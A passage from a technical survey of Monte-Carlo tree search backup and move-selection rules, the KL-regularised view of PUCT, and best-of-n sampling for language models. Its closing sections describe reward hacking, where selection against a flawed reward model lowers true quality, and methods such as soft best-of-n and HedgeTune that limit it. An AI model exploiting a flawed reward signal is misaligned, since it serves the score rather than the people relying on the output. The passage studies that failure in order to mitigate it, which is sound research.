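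From 16,384 simulations on, the mean's shortfall stays at about half a point. Crazy Stone's selection rule probably explains this. It gives every move a minimum probability that doesn't shrink as the search continues, so about a tenth of the visits keep going to moves that look clearly worse. Under UCT, that share would fall towards zero.

Coulom had no exact values to compare with, so he measured each estimate against the value that Mix gave after twice as many simulations. He had also tuned Mix to predict its own later values. Both choices favour Mix. They may also favour the mean over the max in the top rows, because Mix consists mostly of the mean when there are few simulations. For instance, if the leading move has had 20 of the first 128 simulations, the mean makes up 89% of Mix.

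The second table can be used to check this. Mix's average errors link each row to the next, so adding them up allows every row to be compared with Mix's value after 524,288 simulations. Compared with that value, the mean at 128 simulations is too low by 5.2 points on average and the max is too high by 35.1. By the end of the experiment the mean and the max differ by less than a point on average, so the choice of Mix as the standard can't account for the max's error of 35 points.

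Bnaya, Palombo and colleagues had exact values to measure errors against in *Confidence Backup Updates for Aggregating MDP State Values in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2015). They used a sailing problem in which a boat crosses a 10×10 grid under changing winds, and varied the noise in the evaluations. Their own rule takes the highest value among moves that look better than the node's mean and whose results vary less than the node's results as a whole. If no move qualifies, it uses the mean. With heavy noise and enough simulations, this rule was more accurate than the mean, the max or Coulom's operator. With little noise, the mean and max had smaller errors. Coulom's operator reduced the bias of the mean but was less successful than in Go.

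### Between the mean and the max

Bnaya and colleagues point out that finding the best move at a node and estimating the node's value are separate tasks. Visits to weak moves help a search find the best move, but including their scores in the average makes the value estimate worse. Taking the highest value instead causes the winner's curse. *HAVER* (2024), a paper on estimating the largest of several averages, mentions a method called the double estimator, which resembles two-fold cross-validation. It uses half of the data to pick the option that looks best and the other half to estimate that option's value. The estimate is too low on average because the option picked is sometimes not the best one.

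Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed a backup that slides between the two extremes. It is the power mean,

V = ( Σ [ N(a) / N ] · Q(a)^p )^(1/p),

for values that are positive. With p = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as p grows it approaches the max. In the position with one move worth 1.0 and nine worth 0.2, equal visits give 0.28 for p = 1, 0.56 for p = 4 and 0.79 for p = 10.

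The power mean still weights moves by their visits, which limits the influence of a lucky score. Suppose 99 visits went to a move worth 0.5, and one visit to another move scored 1.0. The max is 1.0, the mean is 0.505, and the power mean with p = 4 is 0.52.

Dam and colleagues tested the method on problems without an opponent. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In Copy, it reproduces a string of characters, with 200 possible actions at each step in this test. In PocMan, it collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Results are success rates for FrozenLake and total rewards for the other two.

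| Task | Simulations | Mean | Power mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 65,536 | 0.54 | 0.62 (p = 2.2) | 0.55 |
| FrozenLake | 262,144 | 0.69 | 0.81 (p = 2.2) | 0.69 |
| Copy | 8,192 | 24.5 | 36.0 (p = 3) | 27.9 |
| PocMan | 1,024 | 30.9 | 29.1 (p = 10) | 14.8 |
| PocMan | 65,536 | 32.4 | 53.3 (p = 10) | 15.0 |

In PocMan, running 64 times as many simulations barely improved the reward with mean or max backups, but raised it by more than 80% with the power mean. The power mean also did better than the ordinary mean for almost all values of p in Rocksample, a simulated search for valuable rocks on Mars. Dam and colleagues chose p by raising it until performance began to fall, so these results show what a well-chosen p can achieve. A developer would have to repeat that search for a new problem.

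They also compared their method with MENTS, which uses a softmax backup, a smooth version of the maximum. MENTS was clearly better than the power mean at small budgets in FrozenLake and PocMan, but the power mean overtook it in FrozenLake at the largest budget. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) later placed both methods in one mathematical family, in which a single parameter affects both the backup and the exploration.

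Another approach mixes the two rules on the way up the tree. Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016), in *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, borrowed it from reinforcement learning. After updating a node, the program passes up

λ · (the new result) + (1 − λ) · (the highest value at the node).

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary mean-value backup, while λ = 0 passes only the highest value up the tree. Khandelwal and colleagues tested the method on 12 problems from an international planning competition, with 10,000 simulations for each decision. The best λ did significantly better than the mean in four problems. In Elevators, λ = 0 raised the average reward from −109.67 to −83.95. In several other problems, including Skill Teaching and Game of Life, λ = 1 was best.

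They suspected that the result depended on how many good paths a problem contains, and built a 9×9 grid world to test this. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and each step that didn't reach it lost one point. They then placed barrier cells at random between the start and the goal. Hitting a barrier ended the attempt with a reward of 0.

| Barriers | λ = 1 (mean) | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
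| 0 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| 9 | −1.3 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| 18 | −2.2 | 10.1 | 15.8 |

With no barriers, most paths reach the goal and the mean performs best. With only three barriers, the many failures outweigh the few successes in the average. These tests put the mean at a disadvantage because the program spread its visits evenly over all actions instead of concentrating them on the good ones. But adaptive visits don't always solve the problem. In Elevators, the UCT selection rule did no better than even spreading as long as the backup remained a mean.

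In two-player games, Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, kept two values at each node instead of blending the rules. One is the mean of the playouts. The other comes from a handwritten evaluation function, and the program backs it up by minimax, which takes the best value for whichever player is to move. The selection rule then uses

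(1 − α) · (playout mean) + α · (minimax value).

This method averages the noisy playouts and takes the max over scores from an evaluator that has no random noise. In Breakthrough, a game of racing pieces on a chessboard, the method with α = 0.4 won 82.3% of games against the same program without it. Part of that gain comes from the evaluation function, which adds information. To isolate the effect of the backup, Lanctot and colleagues also played the method against a version that used the evaluation function without minimax, and the method won 67.8% of games.

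They also tested an opponent that switched from the mean to the max once a node had reached a set number of visits. Their method won 81.9% of games when the opponent switched after 100 visits and 63.6% when it switched after 10,000, which fits Coulom's finding that taking the max early is unreliable. The method also helped in Kalah, a board game in which players sow and capture stones. In Lines of Action, it won 59.9% of games against a basic program but only 50.6% against one with an enhancement that already used knowledge of the game. It made no significant difference in Chinese Checkers or the card game Hearts.

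### When more search makes the choice worse

Researchers in the 1980s found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect known as lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in UCT. In their artificial games, every position is a win for one side or the other. A player in a winning position has one move that is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, so at γ = 1 only one move keeps the win.

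They proved that at γ = 1, UCT can choose worse with more search even if it receives the exact value of every position, provided its exploration constant is large enough. This happens because UCT averages the values. Suppose each position has two moves and the program searches every move equally. After one evaluation of each, the right move has a value of +1 and the wrong one −1. One level deeper, both positions beneath the right move are wins, but so is one of the two beneath the wrong move, because the opponent can also blunder. At every level, the right move has one more winning position beneath it than the wrong move, while the number of positions doubles. After eleven full levels the two means differ by only about 0.01, so small differences in which positions the program has reached can decide the choice.

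The proof uses a far larger exploration constant than a programmer would, so Nguyen and Ramanujan also ran experiments. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 simulations. They evaluated positions either by drawing scores at random from the distribution that the chess program Stockfish gives to won or lost positions, or by simulating the results of random playouts. At γ = 1, accuracy fell with more search for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluator they tried. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the program explored widely. At γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

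High γ also occurs in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated it for chess with deep Stockfish searches and found values above 0.9 in roughly 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled. However, neighbouring positions in chess usually have similar prospects, whereas those in their artificial high-γ games have little in common. A chess player who is far ahead therefore tends to stay ahead across most continuations, which makes an average over the subtree informative. Correlation between the true values of nearby positions thus helps mean-value backup, although correlation between their errors limits it.

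Max backup doesn't reliably fix the problem, since minimax search also got worse with depth in these games when γ was 0.7 or higher. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT shows the effect in real applications, and they recommend plotting its performance against the number of simulations before relying on more of them.

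## Why the most visited move is played

At the end of a search, AlphaGo and AlphaZero play the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest mean value.

### Four rules for the final choice

The four final-choice rules described earlier go back to work by Chaslot and colleagues in 2008, and each has a name.

| Rule | Move that the program plays |
|---|---|
| Max child | the one with the highest mean value |
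| Robust child | the one with the most visits |
| Max-robust child | the one that leads on both; if there is none, the search continues until there is |
| Secure child | the one with the highest lower confidence bound |

Highest-value selection is also called max child, and visit-count selection is called robust child. A program that uses max child can still average its evaluations all the way up the tree and take a maximum only once, at the root, so max child is not the same as max backup. Coulom's robust max is a backup rule that uses the most visited move inside the tree to set a node's value.

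The Go program AlphaGo played the most visited move because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than mean values are (Silver et al., 2016). Suppose a move has three evaluations averaging 0.50 and then receives a score of 1.00. Its mean rises to 0.625, but its count only goes from three to four. The high score will probably bring the move more visits, but each visit produces a new evaluation. If the score was a fluke, the new evaluations bring the mean back down and the extra visits stop.

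### What a visit count adds to a mean

Suppose move quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every evaluation has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The Bayesian correction for the winner's curse then multiplies an average over m evaluations by m/(m + 1). A move that scored 3.0 in its only evaluation has an expected quality of 3.0 × 1/2 = 1.5. A move that averaged 2.0 over 16 evaluations has an expected quality of 2.0 × 16/17 ≈ 1.88.

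Highest-value selection plays the move that scored 3.0, although the other move is better on average. The move that scored 3.0 would be the right choice about 30% of the time. A move would need a score of 3.76 from one evaluation, or an average of 2.35 from four, to reach an expected quality of 1.88.

This example justifies correcting the mean for the number of visits, but not yet ignoring the mean. If the first move had averaged 3.0 over 15 evaluations, its expected quality would be 2.81, but visit-count selection would still play the other move because it has one more visit.

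Under an adaptive selection rule, the most visited move rarely has a lower mean than another move for long. UCT always visits the move with the highest sum of mean and exploration bonus, so the sums stay close together over a long search. If two moves have equal sums, the one with more visits has the smaller bonus, so it must have the higher mean. With c = 1 and 1,000 total visits, a move with 800 visits has a bonus of 0.09 and a move with 50 visits has a bonus of 0.37, so their sums are equal only if the first move's mean is 0.28 higher.

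The most visited move is normally also the highest-valued one. The two differ mainly when recent evaluations have changed the moves' mean values and the visit counts don't yet reflect the change. Selecting by value may play a rarely visited move because of a few lucky recent scores, a mistake that selecting by visit count avoids. But selecting by visit count may still play a heavily visited move that has just started to look bad, even after another move has overtaken it in value. Under PUCT, the two can also differ because the prior policy affects the visits, so the count reflects both value and prior.

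### Matching the final choice to the search

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, analysed how the final choice should depend on the way a program has distributed its evaluations. They contrasted testing treatments on seriously ill patients, where every poor treatment harms someone, with testing face creams before a product launch, where only the cream the company finally sells matters. Go programs are in the second situation, since evaluating a bad move does no more harm than evaluating a good one.

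Bubeck and colleagues considered a program that has K options, each with a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, and makes N noisy evaluations in total before recommending one option. Its loss, called simple regret, is the average reward of the best option minus that of the recommended one. They considered two ways of distributing the evaluations, which were giving every option an equal share and using UCB, the bandit rule on which UCT is based. UCB's formula is the same as UCT's with c = √α, where α is a constant above 1.

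They combined these with three ways of making the final choice: taking the option with the highest mean, taking the one with the most evaluations, and choosing at random in proportion to the number of evaluations. The third resembles what AlphaZero does in its training games. The table gives the order of magnitude of the worst-case expected loss they could guarantee.

| Evaluations | Final choice | Loss at most of order |
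|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | highest mean | √(K ln K / N) |
| UCB | most evaluations | √(K ln N / N) |
| UCB | random, in proportion to evaluations | √(K ln N / N) |
| UCB | highest mean | 1 / √(ln N) |

With ten options, 10,000 evaluations and α = 2, the full formulas guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.10 for dividing evaluations equally and choosing the option with the highest mean, and at most 0.27 for using UCB and choosing the most evaluated option. With 1,000,000 evaluations, these bounds fall to 0.010 and 0.033. The bound for using UCB and choosing the highest mean contains an unspecified constant, so its value can't be compared with these, but it falls by only 18% over the same range.

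The proof for visit counts uses the fact that the most visited option must have received at least an average share of the evaluations. If ten options share 10,000 evaluations, the most visited has at least 1,000, and UCB very rarely gives that many to an option whose average reward is more than about 0.27 below the best. The option with the highest mean isn't guaranteed any such minimum. The number of evaluations UCB gives to clearly inferior options grows only with the logarithm of the total, so their means stay noisy even in a long search.

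These are upper bounds, and a weaker bound may only reflect a weaker proof. Bubeck and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 options and rewards of 0 or 1, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. Choosing the option with the highest mean worked better than choosing the most evaluated one. They concluded that their bound for UCB with the highest mean could probably be improved. Their theory gives visit-count selection a good worst-case guarantee, but doesn't show that it usually makes the better choice.

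Their main theorem shows that the fewer evaluations a program uses on inferior options during the search, the larger the expected loss from its final choice must eventually be. For a fixed set of options, the expected loss under equal shares falls exponentially as N grows, but under UCB it can fall no faster than a power of N. The advantage of equal shares appears only in very long searches. With many options and a moderate N, equal shares waste most evaluations on options that already look hopeless, and UCB did better in the simulations.

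Inside a search tree, bad moves should also be avoided because mean-value backup includes every visit in the value of the parent node. This reason doesn't apply at the root, which has no parent. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022) therefore argues for a separate allocation rule there, called Sequential Halving. The program evaluates all candidate moves the same number of times, drops the worse half, and repeats this until only the move it will play is left. With 16 candidates and 64 evaluations, it could evaluate 16 moves once each, then eight moves twice, four moves four times and two moves eight times. The remaining moves in each round have equal counts, so the program can compare their values directly.

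Best-of-n also divides evaluations equally, with one for each response. Every count is 1, so choosing by highest count instead of top score would mean choosing at random. Counts become useful only if some responses receive more evaluations than others, or if the program counts something else, such as how many responses give the same answer. Choosing the highest score is the right rule when evaluations are divided equally, but with only one per response, the formula behind the table gives a maximum loss above 1. That is larger than the full range of scores, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible loss.

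The analysis also assumes that the noise is independent. Shared error is part of an option's average score, so all of these rules treat it as quality.

### A direct comparison in job scheduling

In *DyRo-MCTS*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested both ways of making the final choice on a factory scheduling problem. Jobs arrive at random at a simulated workshop with ten machines, and each job needs two to ten operations in a fixed order. Whenever a machine becomes free, the program decides which waiting job it should process next, aiming to keep jobs from running past their due dates. In the standard setting, the program ran 100 simulations per decision, and each test measured the delays of 5,000 jobs.

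Choosing the job with the most visits gave significantly better schedules than choosing the job with the highest mean, both in ordinary MCTS and in a version by Chen and colleagues that also favours schedules that leave room for new jobs. They suggest that rare, very good outcomes inflate the means of some choices, whereas a choice with a high visit count has done well repeatedly. This is the outlier argument again, and it is plausible here because the search is so short that many choices receive only a few visits.

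The prior policy may also explain part of the result. Chen and colleagues used PUCT with an exploration constant of 3 and values from 0 to 1. After 100 simulations, a job with a prior of 0.4 and 39 visits has a bonus of 3 × 0.4 × 10/40 = 0.30, and so does a job with a prior of 0.1 and nine visits. Unless the values of the two jobs differ considerably, their visits will roughly follow their priors. The most visited job is then often the one the scheduling policy already preferred, so choosing by count uses that policy in a way that choosing by mean does not.

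However, ordinary MCTS with the best policies did improve on those policies alone, reducing delays by 4 to 9%. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of ignoring outliers from the benefit of including the prior.

### When a refutation comes late

A weakness of visit counts is that they never go down. Suppose move a has 600 visits and a mean of 0.6, and move b has 200 visits and a mean of 0.5. The search then finds a strong reply to a, and every further visit to a scores 0.2. Ignoring exploration bonuses, a's mean takes another 200 visits to drop to 0.5. By then a has 800 visits, and b needs 600 more to catch up. If time runs out before then, visit-count selection plays a move that the search has already refuted, while highest-value selection plays b.

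Max-robust child would keep searching until b had caught up, which costs a great deal of time. A cheaper possibility is to use the mean, but only for moves with enough visits to make it reliable. Czech, Willig and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level*, tried this in CrazyAra, a program for a form of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Long forced checkmates are common in this game, so one overlooked reply can decide it. Czech and colleagues found that simply playing the move with the highest mean was unsatisfactory, because moves with few visits can have inflated values. They gave each move a combined score instead:

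(1 − w) · N(a)/N + w · Q′(a).

Here N(a)/N is the move's share of the visits, and w is the weight on value, later set to 0.7. Q′(a) is the move's mean value, rescaled from 0 to 1. The program sets Q′(a) to 0 for any move with less than 33% of the leading move's visits, so a lucky score on a rarely visited move has no effect.

The matches testing the combined score had about 100 games each, starting from 50 opening positions. The opponent was always CrazyAra, running 800 simulations per move and playing the most visited move. Results are listed as wins, losses and draws, followed by the difference in Elo rating. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to scoring about 64% of the available points.

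| Simulations | Visits only | Visits and values |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | the opponent itself | 51–48–1 (+10 ± 69) |
| 1,600 | 80–20–0 (+241 ± 89) | 87–12–1 (+338 ± 111) |
| 2,400 | 93–6–1 (+463 ± 169) | 91–8–0 (+422 ± 149) |

Czech and colleagues concluded that using values helped in searches of fewer than 1,600 simulations, but their matches were too short to establish this. The two rules played each other directly only at 800 simulations, and the result was almost even. At 1,600, the difference between 80 and 87 wins could easily be chance, and at 2,400 the order was reversed. Another version lowered a move's value if the expected continuation looked worse a few moves later. It won 57 games and lost 41 at 800 simulations, which is also within the margin of error. Doubling the number of simulations made far more difference than any of these changes. None of the matches tested a pure highest-value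 rule.

In 2018, AlphaZero's winning rate rose from 5.8% to 14% when it chose its opening moves at random from those whose values were within 1% of the best. This shows that the most visited move isn't always the best one to play. But it is weak evidence about whether values or counts are the better guide, because the change also made AlphaZero's openings more varied.

Czech, Korus and Kersting later adopted a more cautious rule for the same program in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*. It considers only the two most visited moves. If the runner-up has the higher mean, its share of the visits is increased by twice the difference in means, multiplied by the leader's share. Suppose the leader's share is 0.55 and the runner-up's is 0.40, and their means are 0.10 and 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The runner-up gains 2 × 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.165, which raises its share to 0.565,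 above the leader's 0.55, so the program plays it. A runner-up with half the leader's visits would need a mean at least 0.25 higher. In tests at five seconds per move, this change appeared to improve play in crazyhouse and ordinary chess.

### Lower confidence bounds

The secure-child rule handles lucky scores and late refutations with one formula. It plays the move with the highest value of

Q(a) − z · s(a) / √N(a),

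where s(a) is the standard deviation of the evaluations beneath the move and z sets how cautious the program is. Where UCT adds a bonus for uncertainty during the search, the secure-child rule subtracts a penalty for it at the end, when the program has no more time to find out whether the move is good.

The next table shows a search that ends just after finding a refutation of move a and getting some lucky scores for move c. Values run from 0 to 1. The lower bound uses z = 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for every move. The last column is CrazyAra's combined score with w = 0.7.

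| Move | Visits | Mean | Lower bound | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 600 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| b | 350 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| c | 4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Visit-count selection plays a, and highest-value selection plays c. The lower bound and the combined score are both highest for b, which has a good value and enough visits to support it. If c kept its mean of 0.90 for 16 visits, its lower bound would rise to 0.68, and a program selecting by lower bound would play c.

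KataGo, an open-source Go program derived from AlphaZero, uses lower confidence bounds in this way. The formula is least reliable for moves with very few visits. If a move has two evaluations and both are 0.90, their standard deviation is zero and the penalty disappears, so a program needs to handle low counts separately. According to KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!* release notes, a smoother version of the rule that also handled lower visit counts made the program slightly stronger in short searches.

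The formula also treats the evaluations as independent. For move a in the table, it gives the mean a standard error of 0.3/√600 ≈ 0.012. If the errors in each pair of evaluations had a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error would be about 0.096, nearly eight times as large. A high value of z offsets some of this underestimate, but the penalty still shrinks towards zero with more visits, while the shared error does not.

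For best-of-n, using a lower bound doesn't change the ranking if each response has one score and the developer assumes the same noise for all of them, because every score then gets the same penalty. A lower bound could help if the developer knew which scores were noisier, as in the earlier example where the noisiest scores fill the top places.

### Endgames that KataGo misjudges

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo's moves with perfect play in Go endgames that an exact solver can handle. They began with 22 published problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, and used the solver to generate more positions. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a correct move, alone and with a 100-visit search.

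| Positions | Number | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same problems with clearly separated areas | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Positions from reduced versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A small search helped most on the hard problems. Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400. With the strong network, the success rate rose at first and then began to fall.

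One study tracked the visit counts, estimated winning chances and lower confidence bounds of individual moves through two long KataGo searches, but didn't compare ways of choosing the final move. In the first problem, KataGo's estimate for the only winning move rose and then fell, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to a losing move. In the second, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched for longer. The losing moves kept high estimates and high lower bounds throughout.

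When the search finds a refutation late, the bad move still has a high visit count but its mean is falling, so a program can catch the mistake by checking the mean. In the second of these endgames, the mean and the lower bound were misleading too, because the network's evaluations did not distinguish winning moves from losing ones and additional visits only added more mistaken evaluations.

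## How visit counts keep the choice close to the prior policy

Under PUCT, a move's exploration bonus is proportional to its prior probability, so moves that the network favours receive extra visits. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the distribution of visits across moves approximates the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards high values and penalises departure from the prior policy.

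### The policy that visit counts approximate

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same kind of distance that Gao and colleagues used in their curve for best-of-n. For two sets of probabilities p and y over the same options, it is

KL(p ‖ y) = Σ p(a) · ln [ p(a) / y(a) ].

The KL divergence is zero when p and y are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order of p and y matters because KL(p ‖ y) is infinite if y gives zero probability to an option that has nonzero probability under p, while KL(y ‖ p) can stay finite.

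Let P be the prior policy, Q(a) the mean value of move a, K the number of moves and N the number of visits to the position. Grill and colleagues consider the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P ‖ y), with λ = c√N / (K + N),

where c is the exploration constant in PUCT. When N is much larger than K, the weight λ is close to c/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations reduce it to a tenth.

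At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another gains nothing. This means that Q(a) + λP(a)/y(a) must equal the same number α for every move, which gives

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)).

α is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026) point out in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* that the quantity that must be equal for all moves is essentially the PUCT score, with y(a) in place of the move's share of visits. As with UCT, the moves' PUCT scores get closer together during a long search, so the visit shares approach y.

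Suppose move a has a prior of 0.7 and a value of 0.5, and move b has a prior of 0.3 and a value of 0.6. The table compares b's probability under this policy with its probability under the policy proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which comes from using the penalty KL(y ‖ P).

| Weight λ | α | b's share, penalty KL(P ‖ y) | b's share, penalty KL(y ‖ P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.532 | 32% | 32% |
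| 0.1 | 0.655 | 55% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.603 | 93% | 99.99% |

With c = 1, the weight λ is about 0.1 after 100 simulations and 0.01 after 10,000. For λ to be 1 at 100 simulations, c would have to be about 10. At the lowest weight, move a keeps 7% of the visits under AlphaZero's penalty, KL(P ‖ y), but almost none under the reversed one, because KL(P ‖ y) becomes very large when a move with a substantial prior gets almost no visits.

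Move b overtakes a when λ drops below 0.125, which takes about 60 simulations. With two moves, the switch happens when λ equals the difference in value divided by twice the difference in prior probability. If b's value were 0.51 instead of 0.6, the switch would take about 6,400 simulations. Visit-count selection still picks a single move, so in this example the prior affects how many simulations b needs before it is chosen.

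That delay is useful if the values are wrong. Suppose the network consistently gives b a value of 0.6, but b's true value is 0.4. A program that stops within the first 60 simulations plays a, the better move, while a longer search plays b. The prior limits the damage from shared error only while λ is large enough.

How closely visit shares match y also depends on the length of the search. Grill and colleagues proved that with K moves and N simulations, if y stays fixed and every move is counted as having one extra visit, no move's share differs from y by more than (K − 1)/(K + N). This limit is about 0.01 for two moves and 100 simulations. For the 362 moves on a full-size Go board, it is 0.31 after 800 simulations and 0.88 after 50, so the guarantee is weak for short searches. Grill and colleagues found a similar result for UCT, using a different measure of distance whose weight also falls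 roughly as 1/√N.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Best-of-n is also tied to a prior policy, because the base model writes all the candidates. Best-of-n multiplies the base model's probability of a response at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the density of the winner's rank given earlier, as Gui, Garbacea and Veitch show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). With n = 16, a response at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 1/2,000 as likely.

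Researchers long used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. The bound is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.93 nats for n = 1,024.

The true divergence can be much smaller than the formula gives when there are few possible answers. If a model gives two answers with equal probability and the reward model prefers one of them, best-of-n at most doubles the probability of that answer, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. But if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = one in a million, this is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long, varied responses and moderate n.

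In best-of-n, the implied penalty for departing from the base model shrinks quickly as n grows. Beirami and colleagues give the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. This policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Since uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) · ln u), best-of-n is exactly this policy when the reward is ln u and β is 1/(n − 1).

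| N or n | Weight in tree search, c/√N with c = 1 | Weight in best-of-n, 1/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.00098 |

Both weights fall as compute grows. Multiplying the budget by 100 divides the weight in best-of-n by about 100, compared with 10 in tree search.

However, the two numbers in each row are not on a common scale. The tree-search weight applies to mean values, while the best-of-n weight applies to the logarithm of a rank, which has no lower limit. The two KL divergences also have their arguments in opposite orders, and a programmer can change the tree-search weight by changing c. Simulations and samples also take different amounts of compute, since a simulation usually requires one network evaluation and a sample requires an entire response. The table therefore can't show which method stays closer to its prior for a given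 amount of compute.

More simulations in tree search give the program more evidence about its moves, so it makes sense to rely less on the prior as the search continues. Drawing more responses in best-of-n does not make the existing scores more reliable, yet it still allows the choice to move further from the prior policy.

### Softer choices among n responses

One way to keep some restraint is to stop returning the top response every time. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, draw n responses and score them as usual, then pick one at random, with response i having the probability

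exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T).

Here sᵢ is the response's score and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n, and as T grows large, every response becomes equally likely. For the scores 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 1.9 used earlier, a temperature of 1 gives the third response a 42% chance and the fourth a 34% chance. At a temperature of 0.1, these become 88% and 12%. Unlike best-of-n, this rule depends on the gaps between scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving T.

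If the temperature T in soft best-of-n stays fixed while the number of responses n grows, the output approaches the policy that maximises expected score minus T times the KL divergence from the base model. More samples therefore don't keep moving the output further from the base model. For scores between 0 and 1, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved that the KL gap to this policy is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n. With T = 0.5 and 100 responses, this bound is 0.014 nats. With T = 0.1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 nats would take about 55,000 responses. At low temperatures, soft best-of-n can therefore behave much like ordinary best-of-n over any practical range of n.

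Softening the choice lowers average quality when the scores are good. In the earlier example, where quality and noise are both normal with standard deviation 1, the top-scoring of 100 responses has an average quality of 1.77. With soft best-of-n at T = 1, average quality approaches only 1.0 as the number of responses grows. Soft best-of-n does better than best-of-n only if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those with somewhat lower scores.

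Khalaf and colleagues proposed another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of responses random. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many responses. Averaged over the possible values of n, a response at rank u becomes (μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)) times as likely as under the base model. In their numerical checks, the KL divergence from the base model was at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same expected rank. Best-of-Poisson has one setting, μ, whereas soft best-of-n has two, n and T.

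A good trade-off for the reward model's score is not necessarily good for true quality, so Khalaf and colleagues also tested both methods with flawed scores. They sampled 60,000 responses to one prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They set the score equal to true quality for most responses, but reversed the relationship among the top-scoring ones, so that a higher score meant lower quality. Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson both improved at first and then got worse. When the flaw affected the top 5% of scores, soft best-of-n with the best temperature achieved about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

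That comparison used the same n for both methods, so best-of-n was run with an n above the value that works best for it. The flaw was also a kind that softer selection can avoid.

Khalaf and colleagues then trained reward models with 44 million parameters on the preferences of a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the runs with reward hacking, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline that followed. When the small model's scores always conflicted with the larger model's, the best setting ignored them and sampled from the base model.

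Both methods need tuning against true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of responses with reward-model scores and true-quality scores, which may come from a stronger but more expensive judge. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the temperature at which higher scores are no longer associated with higher quality among the responses the method would return. For methods controlled by n or μ, it solves a similar equation for that parameter. A developer with this data could also tune ordinary best-of-n, so softer selection doesn't remove the need to find the hacking threshold.

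Other methods prevent the decline at large n by limiting how much more likely any response can become. Sriraman and Block add a penalty based on a divergence that is zero unless some response becomes more than M times as likely as under the base model. With M = 100, the most selective choice that avoids the penalty is a random pick from the top 1% of scores, however large n is. They proved that, with suitable tuning, the method keeps best-of-n's optimal win rate and its performance doesn't decline with n. Huang and colleagues proved that the expected reward of their method is stable in the same way. Their method uses rejection sampling, which accepts or discards responses at random with probabilities that depend on their scores.

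*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead adjusts the temperature of the base model and uses a weighted combination of several models. Calibrating the weights reduced reward hacking in visual question answering and mathematics.

### Choosing by value in short searches

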